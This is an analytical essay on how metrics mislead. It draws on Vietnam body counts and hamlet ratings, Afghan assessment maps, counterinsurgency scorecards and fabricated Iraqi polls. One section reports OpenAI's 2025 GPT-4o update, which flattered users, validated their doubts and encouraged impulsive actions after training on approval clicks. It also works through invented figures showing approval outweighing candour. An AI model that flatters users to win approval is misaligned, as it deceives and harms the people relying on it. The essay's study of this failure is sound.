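Mushen and Schroden regard inaccuracy as the lesser problem. They argue that even a correct body count was unsuitable for measuring progress in a counterinsurgency, because it came from a failed strategy. The allies' own campaign plan for 1967 assumed that the enemy's goal was to control the people. A battalion could destroy an insurgent company without changing who collected taxes in the nearest village, and could kill villagers' relatives in the process. A correct count would not have shown how the fighting affected the village.

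Askonas defends the count as one useful measure among many. The communists had large, well-equipped units as well as part-time guerrillas, and Westmoreland thought that work in the villages would fail unless someone destroyed those units. His headquarters also received more than 180 metrics, so it was not relying on the body count alone. This is a fair correction to the popular story, but it does not make the count a good measure of popular support, and Askonas adds that nobody knew how to interpret the other data without a clearer strategy. The count was also an ambiguous measure of the large units. The communists could limit their losses by avoiding battle, so a low count might mean that few enemy soldiers remained or that they were waiting for the Americans to leave.

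The harm was greatest in the field. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta, the 9th Infantry Division under Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead and captured 748 weapons, or about 15 dead for every weapon. One would expect a ratio that high if many of the dead were unarmed civilians, although troops may also have failed to recover weapons after air strikes. The army promoted Ewell, even though the officials in charge of pacification were furious because the operation had undone years of their work.

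### Blanken and Lepore's model

Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore, in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (2015), use a formal model to explain why a command might choose a measure like this and what would follow. They borrow the economist's distinction between a principal, who sets a goal, and an agent, who does the work. In plain terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. The principal wants a result that it cannot observe directly, such as a government's secure hold on the countryside.
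2. It picks a metric that tracks this result imperfectly.
3. Because the metric affects the agent's rewards, the agent puts more effort into whatever raises it.
4. The principal also uses the metric as information about how the war is going.

Under these conditions the choice of metric can distort the agent's behaviour, make the principal's assessment too optimistic and prolong the war. All three effects appear in a small example with invented numbers.

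A hypothetical battalion divides 20 working days a month between sweeps against enemy units and security in the villages. Each day of sweeps kills five enemy fighters. The two tasks depend on each other, since insurgents return to a village that nobody guards, while large enemy units can overrun a guarded village if nobody fights them. True progress in a month, measured in points, is therefore the square root of the product of the days of sweeps and the days of village security. The war ends when the total reaches 120 points. Headquarters sees only the number of enemy dead, and in the past it has found that five dead correspond to one point of progress.

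| | Count not rewarded | Count rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Days of sweeps | 10 | 18 |
| Days of village security | 10 | 2 |
| Enemy dead | 50 | 90 |
| True progress per month | 10 | 6 |
| Progress that headquarters infers | 10 | 18 |
| Months needed to end the war | 12 | 20 |
| Months that headquarters expects | 12 | about 7 |

Once promotion depends on the body count, the commander shifts eight days from village work to sweeps. The count rises by 80 percent while true progress falls by 40 percent, so headquarters believes the war is going three times as well as it is. The war takes eight months longer, and headquarters has less reason to change its methods because its numbers have improved. All 90 bodies are real, so the commander misleads headquarters even while reporting honestly. Headquarters' error would be larger if the commander also padded the count.

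These effects depend on what headquarters knows and rewards. If headquarters could also see and reward village security, the commander would have no reason to neglect it. If headquarters knew how the commander had divided the month, it could work out that 15 bodies now went with one point of progress and correct its estimate to six points. The war would still take 20 months, but headquarters would know it. The principal is therefore too optimistic only if it at least partly overlooks how its own reward has changed what the number means.

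A principal may have good reason to accept some distortion, because an agent with no measured target might do little of either task, and 18 days of sweeps achieve more than a month in camp. Telling commanders to stop rewarding imperfect metrics is therefore not a complete solution. Askonas suggests that if headquarters had collected the body count in total secrecy, using it only for information, it would have remained a valuable measure. This is an early form of the argument for separating measures used for reward from measures used for knowledge.

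The army's personnel system strengthened the incentive. Officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months, but building support for a government took much longer. A commander who spent a year on village security might leave before it showed results, while a sweep produced a body count the same day.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short account of the problem on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

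OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the model was trained. In reinforcement learning, the company gives a model a prompt, scores the responses and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

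Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. On the main signal a candid answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. On user approval the candid answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the candid answer's lead is

(1 − *w*) × (0.8 − 0.6) − *w* × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

Training favours candour when *w*, the weight on approval, is zero, but it favours flattery once *w* passes one third, even though the main signal still counts for more than approval. The numbers are invented, but they show that a company can keep a sound reward signal and still cancel its effect by adding a second one.

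OpenAI then tested the new version partly with the same kind of evidence. In an A/B test, it gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. In the invented example, they would prefer the flattering answer by 0.9 to 0.5, so flattery would raise the model's score on a test that was supposed to catch it. This resembles Blanken and Lepore's model, where one metric is used both to motivate and to inform.

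Besides measuring user approval, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results of those that examined behaviour generally looked good. But like the command in Saigon with its 180 metrics, the company lacked the measurement it needed. None of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

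OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Several of them reported that this model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the fault, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable results from its tests and trial users. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had used the model.

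OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

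OpenAI gives favourable approval figures as its reason for releasing the model, which is strong evidence that such figures can lead a company to release a model it should have held back. The evidence that the approval signal caused the sycophancy is weaker. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and named several changes that may have contributed, without saying how much each one mattered. Neither account reports whether the model changed what any user believed.

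There was also no equivalent of the invented body count, because users had no career to protect and many probably did like the answers they gave a thumbs-up. Their clicks may have been a valid measure of immediate approval but a poor measure of whether an answer served them. The same problem appears on a larger scale in usage logs, where users tend to approve of conversations that weaken their own judgement.

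OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but much less with diffuse influence, because a person whose opinions have drifted towards a chatbot's may remain satisfied with it for years.

OpenAI corrected its mistake in days, whereas the American command kept the body count as its main measure for about two years. Much of the difference is that OpenAI's fault was easier to see. The model changed abruptly, so users could compare it with the previous week's version, and the company could still restore that version. If a slight bias grew over a dozen updates, users would see no such sharp contrast, and their approval might rise with each update.

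### Whether every count invites gaming

The hamlet ratings of 1967 suggest that whether officials game a number depends on what they stand to gain or lose from it. The same army was collecting body counts at the time, but hamlet grades played little part in how it evaluated advisers, and Pool and colleagues found no steady inflation in them. *The War in Numbers* judges the ratings probably more realistic than the body count, even though career interests influenced them.

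The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards. A new adviser or a visiting researcher could visit a hamlet and check its grade, but nobody could recount the dead a month after a battle. Officers may have exaggerated body counts partly because they were unlikely to be caught.

A large error also does not prove that anyone gamed a count. Until late 1967, the American command recorded 9,469 South Vietnamese combat deaths for 1966. The correct figure was 11,953. The reports had left out men who reached medical care and then died of their wounds. This undercount of about a fifth is as large as the error that Askonas allows for the body count, but it came from a bad counting rule. Once analysts found the rule, they could correct the figures for past years, which they could not do for a body count that each officer had exaggerated by a different amount.

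An AI company could test whether rewarding user approval changes what that approval means. Before using thumbs-up clicks in training, it could have independent reviewers rate the honesty of a sample of answers and measure how closely their ratings agree with the clicks. After training, it could repeat the comparison with the same instructions to reviewers. If approval had risen but agreed less with the reviewers' ratings, the company could no longer interpret the clicks as it had before.

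## Many ratings combined into one score

American advisers rated some 11,000 to 13,000 South Vietnamese hamlets, far more than anyone in Saigon or Washington could consider one by one. Officials wanted a single figure, and they usually quoted the percentage of people living in relatively secure places. In Afghanistan forty years later, the American-led coalition combined ratings of about 400 districts into averages and coloured maps. Combining ratings in these ways can mislead even when every rating is correct.

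### From hamlet grades to a national percentage

Under the original Hamlet Evaluation System, the calculation had three steps:

1. The command gave each letter grade a number and averaged the adviser's 18 grades for a hamlet.
2. It counted the hamlet as relatively secure if the average came to a C or better.
3. It added up the people in those hamlets and divided by the total population it had counted.

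Each step discarded information. A hamlet with a strong militia and no school could have the same average as one with a good school and no militia, and a hamlet that barely earned a C counted the same as one with an A.

A Pentagon analysis reprinted in the Southeast Asia Intelligence Division's *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War* (1975) classed 10,454 of 12,246 hamlets, or 85 percent, as insecure. That figure depended heavily on the analyst's cutoff between secure and insecure. It also measured the share of hamlets, which can differ widely from the share of people living in them because hamlets vary in size.

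The same analysis covered hamlets with Combined Action Platoons, in which small teams of Marines lived alongside village militia. These hamlets had an average security score "nearly twice" that of the whole northern military region. That ratio depends on how the analyst numbered the grades. Suppose the averages were 3.2 and 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, a ratio of 1.9. If the same grades were numbered from 0 to 4, the averages would be 2.2 and 0.7, and the ratio would be 3.1. The hamlets with Marines may well have been safer, but the ratio does not measure how much safer.

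### District colours in Afghanistan

Stephen Downes-Martin's *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken* (2011) draws on his six weeks in the country as an adviser to a Marine commander. He found that one regional command had its assessors code answers from 1 to 5 and then averaged the codes. Staffs produced maps for senior commanders that showed each district in one of five colours, with white for districts nobody had assessed. They also gave each province separate colours for security, governance and development, and an overall colour that matched the average of the three. Downes-Martin watched briefers struggle to explain what the overall colour meant in operational terms.

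Army doctrine encouraged combining ratings into one score. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst who had worked on assessments in Iraq and Afghanistan, criticised the army's sample method in an article that the Naval War College (2011) published alongside Downes-Martin's. The method took weighted averages of numbers with different units. For example, the average of 40 schools and 10 miles of road is 25, but measuring the same road as 16 kilometres raises it to 28. Schroden also called the weights subjective and probably arbitrary, and objected that adding up separate effects assumes they are independent, which is unlikely in a war.

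### Downes-Martin's critique

Downes-Martin mainly argues that nobody had a numerical theory of counterinsurgency, so nobody could calculate from the numbers whether a campaign would succeed. He compares the assessor to Robert Norton, an artilleryman who published a book on gunnery in 1628. Norton could measure the weight of the ball, the amount of powder and the angle of the barrel. But Newton did not publish his laws of motion until 1687, so Norton had to judge for himself where a shot would land. Gunners' judgement in that period was better than the published calculations, which were precise but wrong.

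Downes-Martin's best-known complaint is that averaging the codes from 1 to 5 is meaningless, a practice he calls "junk arithmetic". The codes are ordered categories, so a 4 is better than a 3, but they don't measure by how much. Military pay grades are also ordered, with a captain at 3, a major at 4 and a brigadier general at 7, but a captain and a major together don't equal a brigadier general.

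That goes a little too far. If every district in a region moves up a category, the average rises under any numbering that keeps the categories in order, so it is sound to conclude that the region improved. But when some districts rise and others fall, the change in the average can depend on the numbering. Suppose one district goes from 4 to 5 because its clinic improves, while another goes from 2 to 1 because the Taliban take it over. The average stays the same only because the numbering treats the two steps as equal.

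One assessment described the Afghan police as "nearly 100 percent filled" when they had too many patrolmen and too few officers and sergeants. A hypothetical force with 1,100 men for 1,000 patrol posts and 80 for 200 senior posts would be 98 percent full but have only 40 percent of its leaders. Staffs also announced trends based on small changes in polls. District polls had a margin of error of about 10 points, and Downes-Martin wanted a change of about 20 before anyone claimed a trend. Sampling error alone would require a difference of only about 14 points (10 × √2) between two independent polls, but he suspected that fraud and intimidation made the true margins much larger. One assessment display offered only "improving", "static" and "declining", so an officer could not report that the trend was unknown.

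He found the choice of measures just as weak. One staff had taken its list "from a book or paper", borrowed some measures from Iraq and added a few of its own. At a meeting in Washington, someone proposed child mortality as a measure of development. When asked how it related to the insurgency, the person replied that Afghan families care about their children. No officer present could explain why the coalition should or should not collect it. Other staffs dropped measures that were hard to collect, without telling the commander or checking whether those measures mattered.

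Headquarters demanded so many numbers that some people invented them. The head of planning at a civilian organisation told Downes-Martin that he made up any figures he didn't have. When a colonel asked troops whether they did the same, they shuffled their feet and asked if it was a trick question. Downes-Martin also blamed officers' habit of optimism, which they need when leading people but should put aside when assessing risk. Obvious errors and good-news stories made civilian leaders distrust commanders' judgement and demand still more numbers.

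He chose not to name most of the units he criticised, so readers cannot tell how common each fault was. Schroden reached similar conclusions from five years' experience, but the two men had discussed their work, so their accounts are not fully independent. Anyone can check the faults in the arithmetic without relying on either account.

### Three worked examples

Imagine three regions with ten districts each. The table shows how many districts in each region have each rating, with 5 the best:

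| Region | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Divided | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A commander with spare troops should treat these regions very differently, since half the districts in the divided region are in the worst possible condition and the other half need no help. The same problem arises within a district. The coalition rated each whole district at one of five points between support for the government and support for the insurgents. One staff proposed a neutral rating for a district split evenly between the two sides. Downes-Martin notes that the scale came from a model that had spread the population across all five categories, so the coalition had taken a description of many groups and used it to give a whole district one rating.

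A percentage above a threshold creates a different problem, because it changes only when a score crosses the threshold. Suppose a country has 1,000 hamlets of equal population and counts a hamlet as secure if it scores at least 2.5. At first, 400 hamlets score 3.5, 300 score 2.45 and 300 score 1.5, so 40 percent of people live in secure hamlets. If the middle group rises to 2.55, that percentage rises to 70, although the average score rises by only 0.03. If instead the best 400 hamlets fall from 3.5 to 2.6, the average drops by 0.36 but the percentage stays at 40.

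In Vietnam, rounding a hamlet's rating affected its chance of being bombed. After the 1970 redesign, the computer in Saigon rounded each rating to the nearest whole number before printing it, and air force planners used the rounded rating as one of several factors in choosing targets. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with those just above it. Hamlets at 2.49 and 2.51 were practically the same, but the first was printed as a 2 and the second as a 3. Hamlets just below a threshold were significantly more likely to be bombed.

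Because the two groups were alike beforehand, Dell and Querubin could use the difference to estimate what bombing did. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the probability that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points; the average across their sample was 38 percent. The damage lowered the next quarter's security score, which made further bombing more likely. They found no such effects during a 1969 trial, when the command calculated the scores but did not circulate them, which is good evidence that the printed scores themselves caused the effects.

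The combined score can also change when the set of rated districts changes. If 80 of 100 districts are rated 3 and the other 20 are rated 1, the average is 2.6. If those 20 become too dangerous to visit, they go unrated and turn white on the map, and the average of the rest is 3.0. The region appears to have improved, although no district has improved and assessors know less than before.

The secure share of a population can also rise because people move. If 40 percent of a population live in secure places and another 20 percent flee there from insecure villages, the secure share rises to 60 percent without any village becoming safer. Some American strategists hoped bombing would drive people into the cities, where the government could control them more easily. If this had worked, the pacification figure would have risen as people left the countryside. Dell and Querubin found that bombing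 caused little migration, if any.

### Rates of harmful AI conversations

An AI company that reports a single rate of harmful conversations is also reporting an average. As an illustration, suppose that 1 in 1,300 conversations is seriously distorting, a rate that comes from usage logs, and that every user has 1,000 conversations a year, or about three a day. If each conversation carries the same independent risk, the share of users with at least one seriously distorting conversation in a year is

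1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^1,000 ≈ 54 percent.

Now suppose that a few users have all the affected conversations, and that every conversation they have is affected. Then only 1 user in 1,300 is affected, or under 0.1 percent. In an intermediate case, where a tenth of users face ten times the average risk and the rest face none, almost exactly 10 percent of users are affected.

The company would report 1 in 1,300 in all three cases, but they call for different responses. If more than half of users each had an occasional bad conversation, the company should probably look for a fault in the model's ordinary behaviour. If a tiny group had hundreds each, it should find out who they are and whether they need help. The rate alone can't show how the conversations are distributed, so neither 54 percent nor 0.1 percent is an estimate of what is happening. A company that can link conversations to accounts could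 publish how many users had no bad conversations, one, several or many.

The rate would also change with the mix of conversations. Suppose a company handles a million conversations, of which 100,000 are about personal matters, and 769 of those are seriously distorting. If automated coding then adds another million harmless conversations, the rate falls from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 2,600, even though the number of distorting conversations hasn't changed. Reporting personal and coding conversations separately would prevent this misleading drop.

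### Downes-Martin's proposed repair

Downes-Martin wanted staffs to combine evidence by argument instead of by averaging. He would start with one question for each region: how likely is it that the conditions the coalition wants will last if it hands the region to the Afghan government on a given date, and what are the risks? The staff would then work through these steps:

1. Identify the objectives and the intended end state in the commander's orders.
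2. Ask why each requirement matters, and keep asking until the answers connect it to the end state. Write the chain of reasons in plain English.
3. Use that account to choose topics and measures. If the government's tax base matters, for example, the measures might include revenue collected, revenue stolen and taxes avoided.
4. Ask people in the field to describe those topics, with whatever numbers they have.
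5. Make the strongest case that the handover will fail and the strongest case that it will succeed, ideally with separate teams.
6. Have a senior assessor decide between them, and record both cases with the evidence.

He would also have different people answer headquarters' requests, so that those requests did not crowd out the region's own assessment. If a staff could not collect an important measure, it would have to tell the commander.

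A footnote in his article shows why he preferred descriptions to bare numbers. An officer told several generals that an area had seven schools, but another credible source had said three. The area had three brick schools and four in tents. Either number alone would have misled someone, but one sentence describing the buildings would have explained the difference.

The coalition headquarters later adopted written accounts, but Downes-Martin offers no evidence that his method makes better forecasts. The method still depends on a senior officer's judgement, and he describes the pressure on officers to be optimistic. The written opposing case makes that judgement easier to challenge. Because he asks for a likelihood and a date, an outsider could also test the method by recording the forecasts and checking them after the handover.

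### Why leaders still need totals

A commander with ten spare battalions cannot read 400 essays or send troops everywhere. Someone has to decide which districts need troops most, which means comparing districts by a common standard. Without a total score, the commander would still have to compare them, and the method might only be hidden. The National Interest's *David Petraeus and the Afghanistan Report Card* adds that troops in a small area see the war "through a soda straw" and may assume that conditions elsewhere are the same. It argues for combining local views methodically, with attention to the dangers. Downes-Martin agrees that district assessments should feed into regional ones but objects to averaging them.

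One advantage of averaging is that independent errors partly cancel. Across some 12,000 hamlets, advisers' random mistakes would barely move the national average, although any bias they shared would remain. This supports the view of Pool and colleagues that the hamlet ratings were more useful for assessing the country than a single hamlet.

Averaging also cannot settle a disagreement over what to count. The Afghanistan Analysts Network (2011) reported that the coalition found insurgent attacks in July to September 2011 down by more than a quarter from the same months of 2010, while the Afghanistan NGO Safety Office, which advised aid groups, found them up by 24 percent. An average of the two would show almost no change, which neither organisation had found. It would be more useful to compare how each one defined an attack and learned of it.

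### RAND's scorecard

The best evidence for combining many factors into one score comes from RAND, where Christopher Paul and colleagues studied 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. Their scorecard has 15 good factors, such as a competent government, and 12 bad ones, such as the use of collective punishment together with escalating repression. Every factor counts equally, and the score is

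good factors present − bad factors present.

The scores ran from −10 to +13. If mixed outcomes are counted for the side they favoured, the government won all eight wars that scored +5 or more and lost all 22 that scored zero or less. No war scored in between. Downes-Martin's objection to averaging ranks doesn't apply to the scorecard, which counts factors that are either present or absent. Because the factors had equal weights, the researchers also couldn't adjust the weights to fit the results.

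In early 2011 Paul asked 11 experts to score Afghanistan. They were deliberately pessimistic, counting a good factor only if it was present across most of the area of conflict, but a bad one if it was more than an isolated incident. A factor scored half a point if fewer than 70 percent of the experts agreed on it. Afghanistan got 8 points for good factors and 4.5 for bad ones, and its net score of +3.5 fell in the gap between the scores of past losses and past wins.

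The perfect separation is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers chose the factors and found the cut-offs using the same 30 wars. Anyone scoring a finished war can also know who won, and may be more willing to rate the winning government as competent. RAND's results show that a much simpler rule would have done as well. Every winning government had substantially disrupted the insurgents' supply of recruits, money and other practical support, and no losing government had. The perfect separation therefore gives no reason to prefer the sum of 27 factors to this single one. The two rules gave different results for Afghanistan in 2011. The coalition had not disrupted the insurgents' support, so the single factor put the war with the losses, while the total score fell in the gap between losses and wins.

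Paul, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *Counterinsurgency Scorecard*, repeated the exercise with a larger set of wars and one fewer bad factor:

| | 2011 scorecard | 2013 scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Past insurgencies | 30 | 71 |
| Lowest score in a government win | +5 | +2 |
| Afghanistan's good factors | 8 | 8 |
| Afghanistan's bad factors | 4.5 | 6 |
| Afghanistan's score | +3.5 | +2 |
| Position | Between losses and wins | Level with the lowest wins |

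The new scorecard again separated every past win from every past loss. Afghanistan moved into the winning group, which Paul and colleagues took as a sign of overall progress since 2011. But its score had fallen, and it had more bad factors even though the new list had fewer possible ones. It moved because the comparison group now included wins with lower scores. Under the 2011 cut-offs, its score of +2 would have left it in the gap between wins and losses.

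The Afghan government fell to the Taliban in August 2021. The 2013 score described conditions while coalition troops were still there, so the collapse doesn't refute it. The expert panel had worried that the good practices would not survive the troops' departure. Paul and colleagues also warned that sorting past wars correctly did not guarantee a correct forecast. A proper test would fix the factors, scoring rules and cut-offs in advance, apply them to wars still in progress and wait for the results. Designing a similar scorecard for AI's influence on a population would be harder, because there are no finished cases with agreed outcomes to use in choosing the factors.

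## Opinion surveys

Assessors who use hamlet ratings, body counts and scorecards estimate what a population thinks without asking it. Before 1970, American officials in Vietnam had only scattered surveys and the villager interviews that were used to test the hamlet ratings in 1967. In January 1970 they began a monthly survey of rural opinion, the Pacification Attitude Analysis System. The coalition in Afghanistan later relied on polls too. A survey measures opinion more directly than a count of attacks does, provided that interviewers can reach people, actually conduct the interviews and get honest answers.

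### Conversations with Vietnamese villagers

*A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprinted the Pentagon's reports on the survey system. Up to 100 South Vietnamese interviewers spoke to about 3,000 rural people a month in 30 to 33 provinces. They memorised the questions before entering a hamlet, used cover stories to hide their link with the government, worked the questions into a conversation and coded the answers straight afterwards. Most people discussed only one of three subjects (security, politics or development), so each month's results on any subject came from about 1,000 people.

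The answers had some validity. In August 1970 interviewers asked which tickets would win the Senate election, and the replies put the top three in the correct order. From April to June, when enemy attacks rose to about 436 a month, 21 percent of respondents said security was worse than the month before. From October to December only 6 percent did. But in 37 hamlets where interviews took place before and after a terrorist incident, analysts expected people to feel less safe afterwards. Instead, more respondents said security had improved than worsened, and the analysts could not explain why.

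The wording of a question could make the same month look good or bad. In October 1970, about half of respondents said security was better than in September, but 59 percent said insurgents could enter their hamlet at night, and 62 percent said it was not safe enough to take down the fortifications.

Villagers also had reason to be careful about what they told interviewers. The Pentagon's analysts thought respondents saw the interviewers as strangers and often connected them with the government, whatever their cover story. When asked how the war would end, about three in ten people predicted a government victory. In October, November and December, more than 1,000 people answered each month, and 0 percent predicted a communist victory. Some villagers may have been sincerely confident in the government, but it is hard to believe that practically nobody in the countryside expected the communists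 to win, as they did in 1975.

Respondents criticized other things more freely. More than 60 percent rated the National Police ineffective in every quarter of 1970, and in April 1971 only 35 percent of rural respondents said they liked Americans. An analyst could therefore trust the system's results on the police more than those on the outcome of the war, because an honest answer about the war might have sounded like sympathy for the enemy.

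Interviewers also filled quotas rather than sampling at random. People in C-rated hamlets made up 51 percent of respondents in January 1970 but only 26 percent of the rural population. By October they made up 37 percent of respondents. If 40 percent of people in C hamlets and 60 percent of people elsewhere felt safe, and nobody changed their mind, the survey's figure would still rise from 50 to 53 percent between January and October. This rise is too small to explain the larger swings of 1970, but it could easily be mistaken for modest progress. Analysts corrected most months' results for geography, but not those for January, February and December.

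Provincial results were much less reliable. About 30 people in each province answered questions on each subject, and even a random sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 points.

### Polling in Afghanistan

The coalition's headquarters ran a quarterly nationwide poll in Afghanistan, some regional commands commissioned their own, and the non-profit Asia Foundation surveyed the country every year. Katherine Banko, a Canadian defence scientist, describes the errors in such polls in a chapter of the NATO volume by Williams and colleagues.

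Interviewers could not reach much of the population. Some travelled on foot or by donkey, worked only around midday and hid from insurgents, who might kill someone carrying completed forms. When they could not get to the chosen villages, they sometimes abandoned the sampling plan and questioned passers-by. Nobody can correct for the missing people without knowing what they think. If interviewers cannot reach 20 percent of a population, and 60 percent of the rest support the government, total support could range from 48 percent (if none of the missing people support it) to 68 percent (if all of them do). The published margin of error, often about 3 points, covers only chance variation in sampling the people interviewers could have reached.

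In Vietnam, the army's opinion survey on the 1972 communist offensive drew mainly on people in the safer A and B hamlets. Of these people, 24 percent said security had worsened, compared with 6 to 10 percent in earlier months. The true rise was probably larger, because the survey largely missed the more dangerous hamlets.

Fear affected the people whom interviewers did reach. Afghan interviews often took place in front of two to 15 other people, so respondents had no privacy from relatives and neighbours. In The Asia Foundation's 2012 poll, more than half of respondents said they would feel uncomfortable criticising the government in public, and 80 percent said the government was doing a good or very good job. An assessor can learn very little from the second result without seeing the first.

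People also shape their answers to suit whoever they think is asking. In early rounds of a poll in Kandahar province, few respondents said they supported the Taliban. When interviewers asked instead whether others in the community did, 70 percent or more said there was support in their village. The indirect question probably revealed support that people had been hiding, but 70 percent is not an estimate of how many Afghans there supported the Taliban, because if a village of 500 has one well-known supporter, all 500 could truthfully answer yes.

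Many people refused to answer, especially when interviewers asked about girls' schooling, support for insurgents or whether coalition troops treated Afghans with respect. The contractor grouped refusals with "don't know" and other replies, so analysts could not tell frightened people from uninformed ones.

Commands used these polls despite their faults. Banko writes that staffs picked out single results that supported their view. Bob Crowley, an army colonel who advised American commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, called the surveys "totally unreliable" in an interview quoted by Morris in *It has been over a year since the US State Department said*. He said they nonetheless reinforced the belief that everything the Americans were doing was right.

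### Did interviewers in Iraq invent answers?

An interviewer who is afraid to enter a neighbourhood, or who wants to be paid sooner, can make up the interviews. In 2011 the economist Michael Spagat and the pollster Steve Koczela analysed five polls of Iraqis that the firms D3 Systems and KA Research conducted between 2005 and 2008. *Censorship and Self-Censorship in Research on the Iraq War* (Spagat 2016) describes the evidence and what happened when they circulated it.

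The data identified the supervisor responsible for each interview. Seven supervisors, who oversaw about 30 percent of the interviews, had results that looked very unlike everyone else's. Spagat gives the figures in Sense About Science USA's *Suspicious supervisors and suspect surveys* (2016):

- In one poll, all 684 of their respondents said they owned a short-wave radio, and all said they never listened to it. About 40 percent of other respondents owned one, and their listening varied widely.
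- One questionnaire asked about interest in current events twice. The two answers had a correlation of 0.52 for other supervisors and −0.02 for these seven, as if people had forgotten their opinion within the hour.
- In one set of interviews, a household watched television from 8:30 to 9:00, the next household from 9:00 to 9:30, the next from 9:30 to 10:00, and so on until midnight.
- Asked how an American withdrawal would affect violence, none of their 180 respondents chose "no effect either way". Of 381 other respondents, 42 did.

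If each of the 180 respondents had the same 11% chance as the others of choosing the neutral answer, the probability that none of them would choose it was about 0.89¹⁸⁰, or less than one in a billion. This calculation assumes that people in different parts of Iraq held similar opinions, and that assumption became the main point of dispute.

D3's lawyers threatened to sue the researchers, and Spagat did not release the paper until 2016. Matthew Warshaw, a D3 vice president, said in HuffPost's *Emmy-Winning Iraq Polls May Have Been Tainted By Fabrication, Researchers Say* (2016) that the firm took legal action only because the researchers had sent the paper to its clients before sending it to D3. The researchers said D3 had received it first. In their letter, the lawyers called the findings false but did not identify an error.

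The most detailed defence came from a client, Langer Research Associates, whose *Reply to Spagat* (2016) examines four other Iraqi polls that the same firms had carried out for ABC News. Langer found most of the same patterns, including universal ownership of short-wave radios among the suspect supervisors' respondents. It argued that the unused answers, those no respondent chose, came from comparing a small group of supervisors with a much larger one. In one of the polls, every supervisor had questions with unused answers, and an unaccused supervisor in Anbar province had as many such questions as the accused one there. Langer also suggested that opinion in Baghdad, Anbar and Diyala, where the suspect supervisors mostly worked, might have been unusually uniform because conditions were so extreme. It had photographs and journals of the fieldwork, and considered it implausible that seven supervisors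 had conspired.

Langer is right that smaller groups leave more answers unused. If 2 percent of people would choose an answer, there is about a 30 percent chance that nobody in a supervisor's 60 interviews will choose it. But the suspect supervisors in that ABC poll had 719 interviews together, and the chance that none of 719 people would choose such an answer is about one in two million. Group size therefore cannot explain many of the gaps, and Langer's case depends on real differences between regions.

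*Fake Data and the War in Iraq* (Spagat, 2019) provides a better test of those differences by comparing the suspect data with another company's survey, which used the same questionnaire at the same time in the same regions. In that survey, 66 percent of people rated their water supply good or very good, and 77 percent said the same of mobile telephone service. None of the suspect supervisors' 443 respondents gave either service those ratings. Of these respondents, 245 called the water supply poor and 198 called it very poor, and the same two totals recur for electricity, landlines, mobile telephones, rubbish collection and traffic management. Neither regional opinion nor poor training can easily explain these results.

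The evidence of fabrication in these surveys is strong, but it does not establish whether ABC's polls contained fabricated data, because Spagat did not receive the data he requested. The State Department, which sponsored dozens of polls in Iraq, told Morris that it had not concluded that any of its data there were fabricated. Fabrication on this scale would distort a survey's results. If 30 percent of the interviews were invented and no one in them praised the water supply, a true approval figure of 66 percent would be reported as 46 percent.

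Some researchers estimate that in about a fifth of international surveys, at least 5 percent of the interviews are duplicates or near duplicates. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, disputes this and thinks the share of such surveys is probably lower.

### Questions that hide individual answers

A survey can reduce the danger of honesty by making it impossible for the interviewer to know what a person thinks. In a list experiment, researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. They read the first group a list of, say, four harmless items and ask how many the person supports, but not which ones. The second group hears the same list with a sensitive item added, such as support for an armed group. The share of people who support the sensitive item is then

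average number in the second group − average number in the first group.

In a list experiment, one group of respondents says how many items on a list they support, and a second group does the same for a list that also includes an armed group. If the first group averages 1.9 items and the second averages 2.2, the difference is 0.3, so about 30 percent of people support the armed group. A person in the second group who answers "two" has not revealed whether the armed group is one of them.

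The method assumes that people count honestly and that adding the item does not change how they count the others. It does not protect anyone who supports all five items, since the answer "five" reveals their support for each one. A careful designer therefore chooses the harmless items so that few people would support all of them.

The privacy a list experiment gives respondents also makes its estimates less precise. If each of the two groups has 500 people, and their answers have a standard deviation of one item, the margin of error on an estimate of 30 percent is about 12 points. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points. A list experiment would need roughly 19 times as many people to match that, so it is better for finding a large hidden opinion than for tracking small monthly changes.

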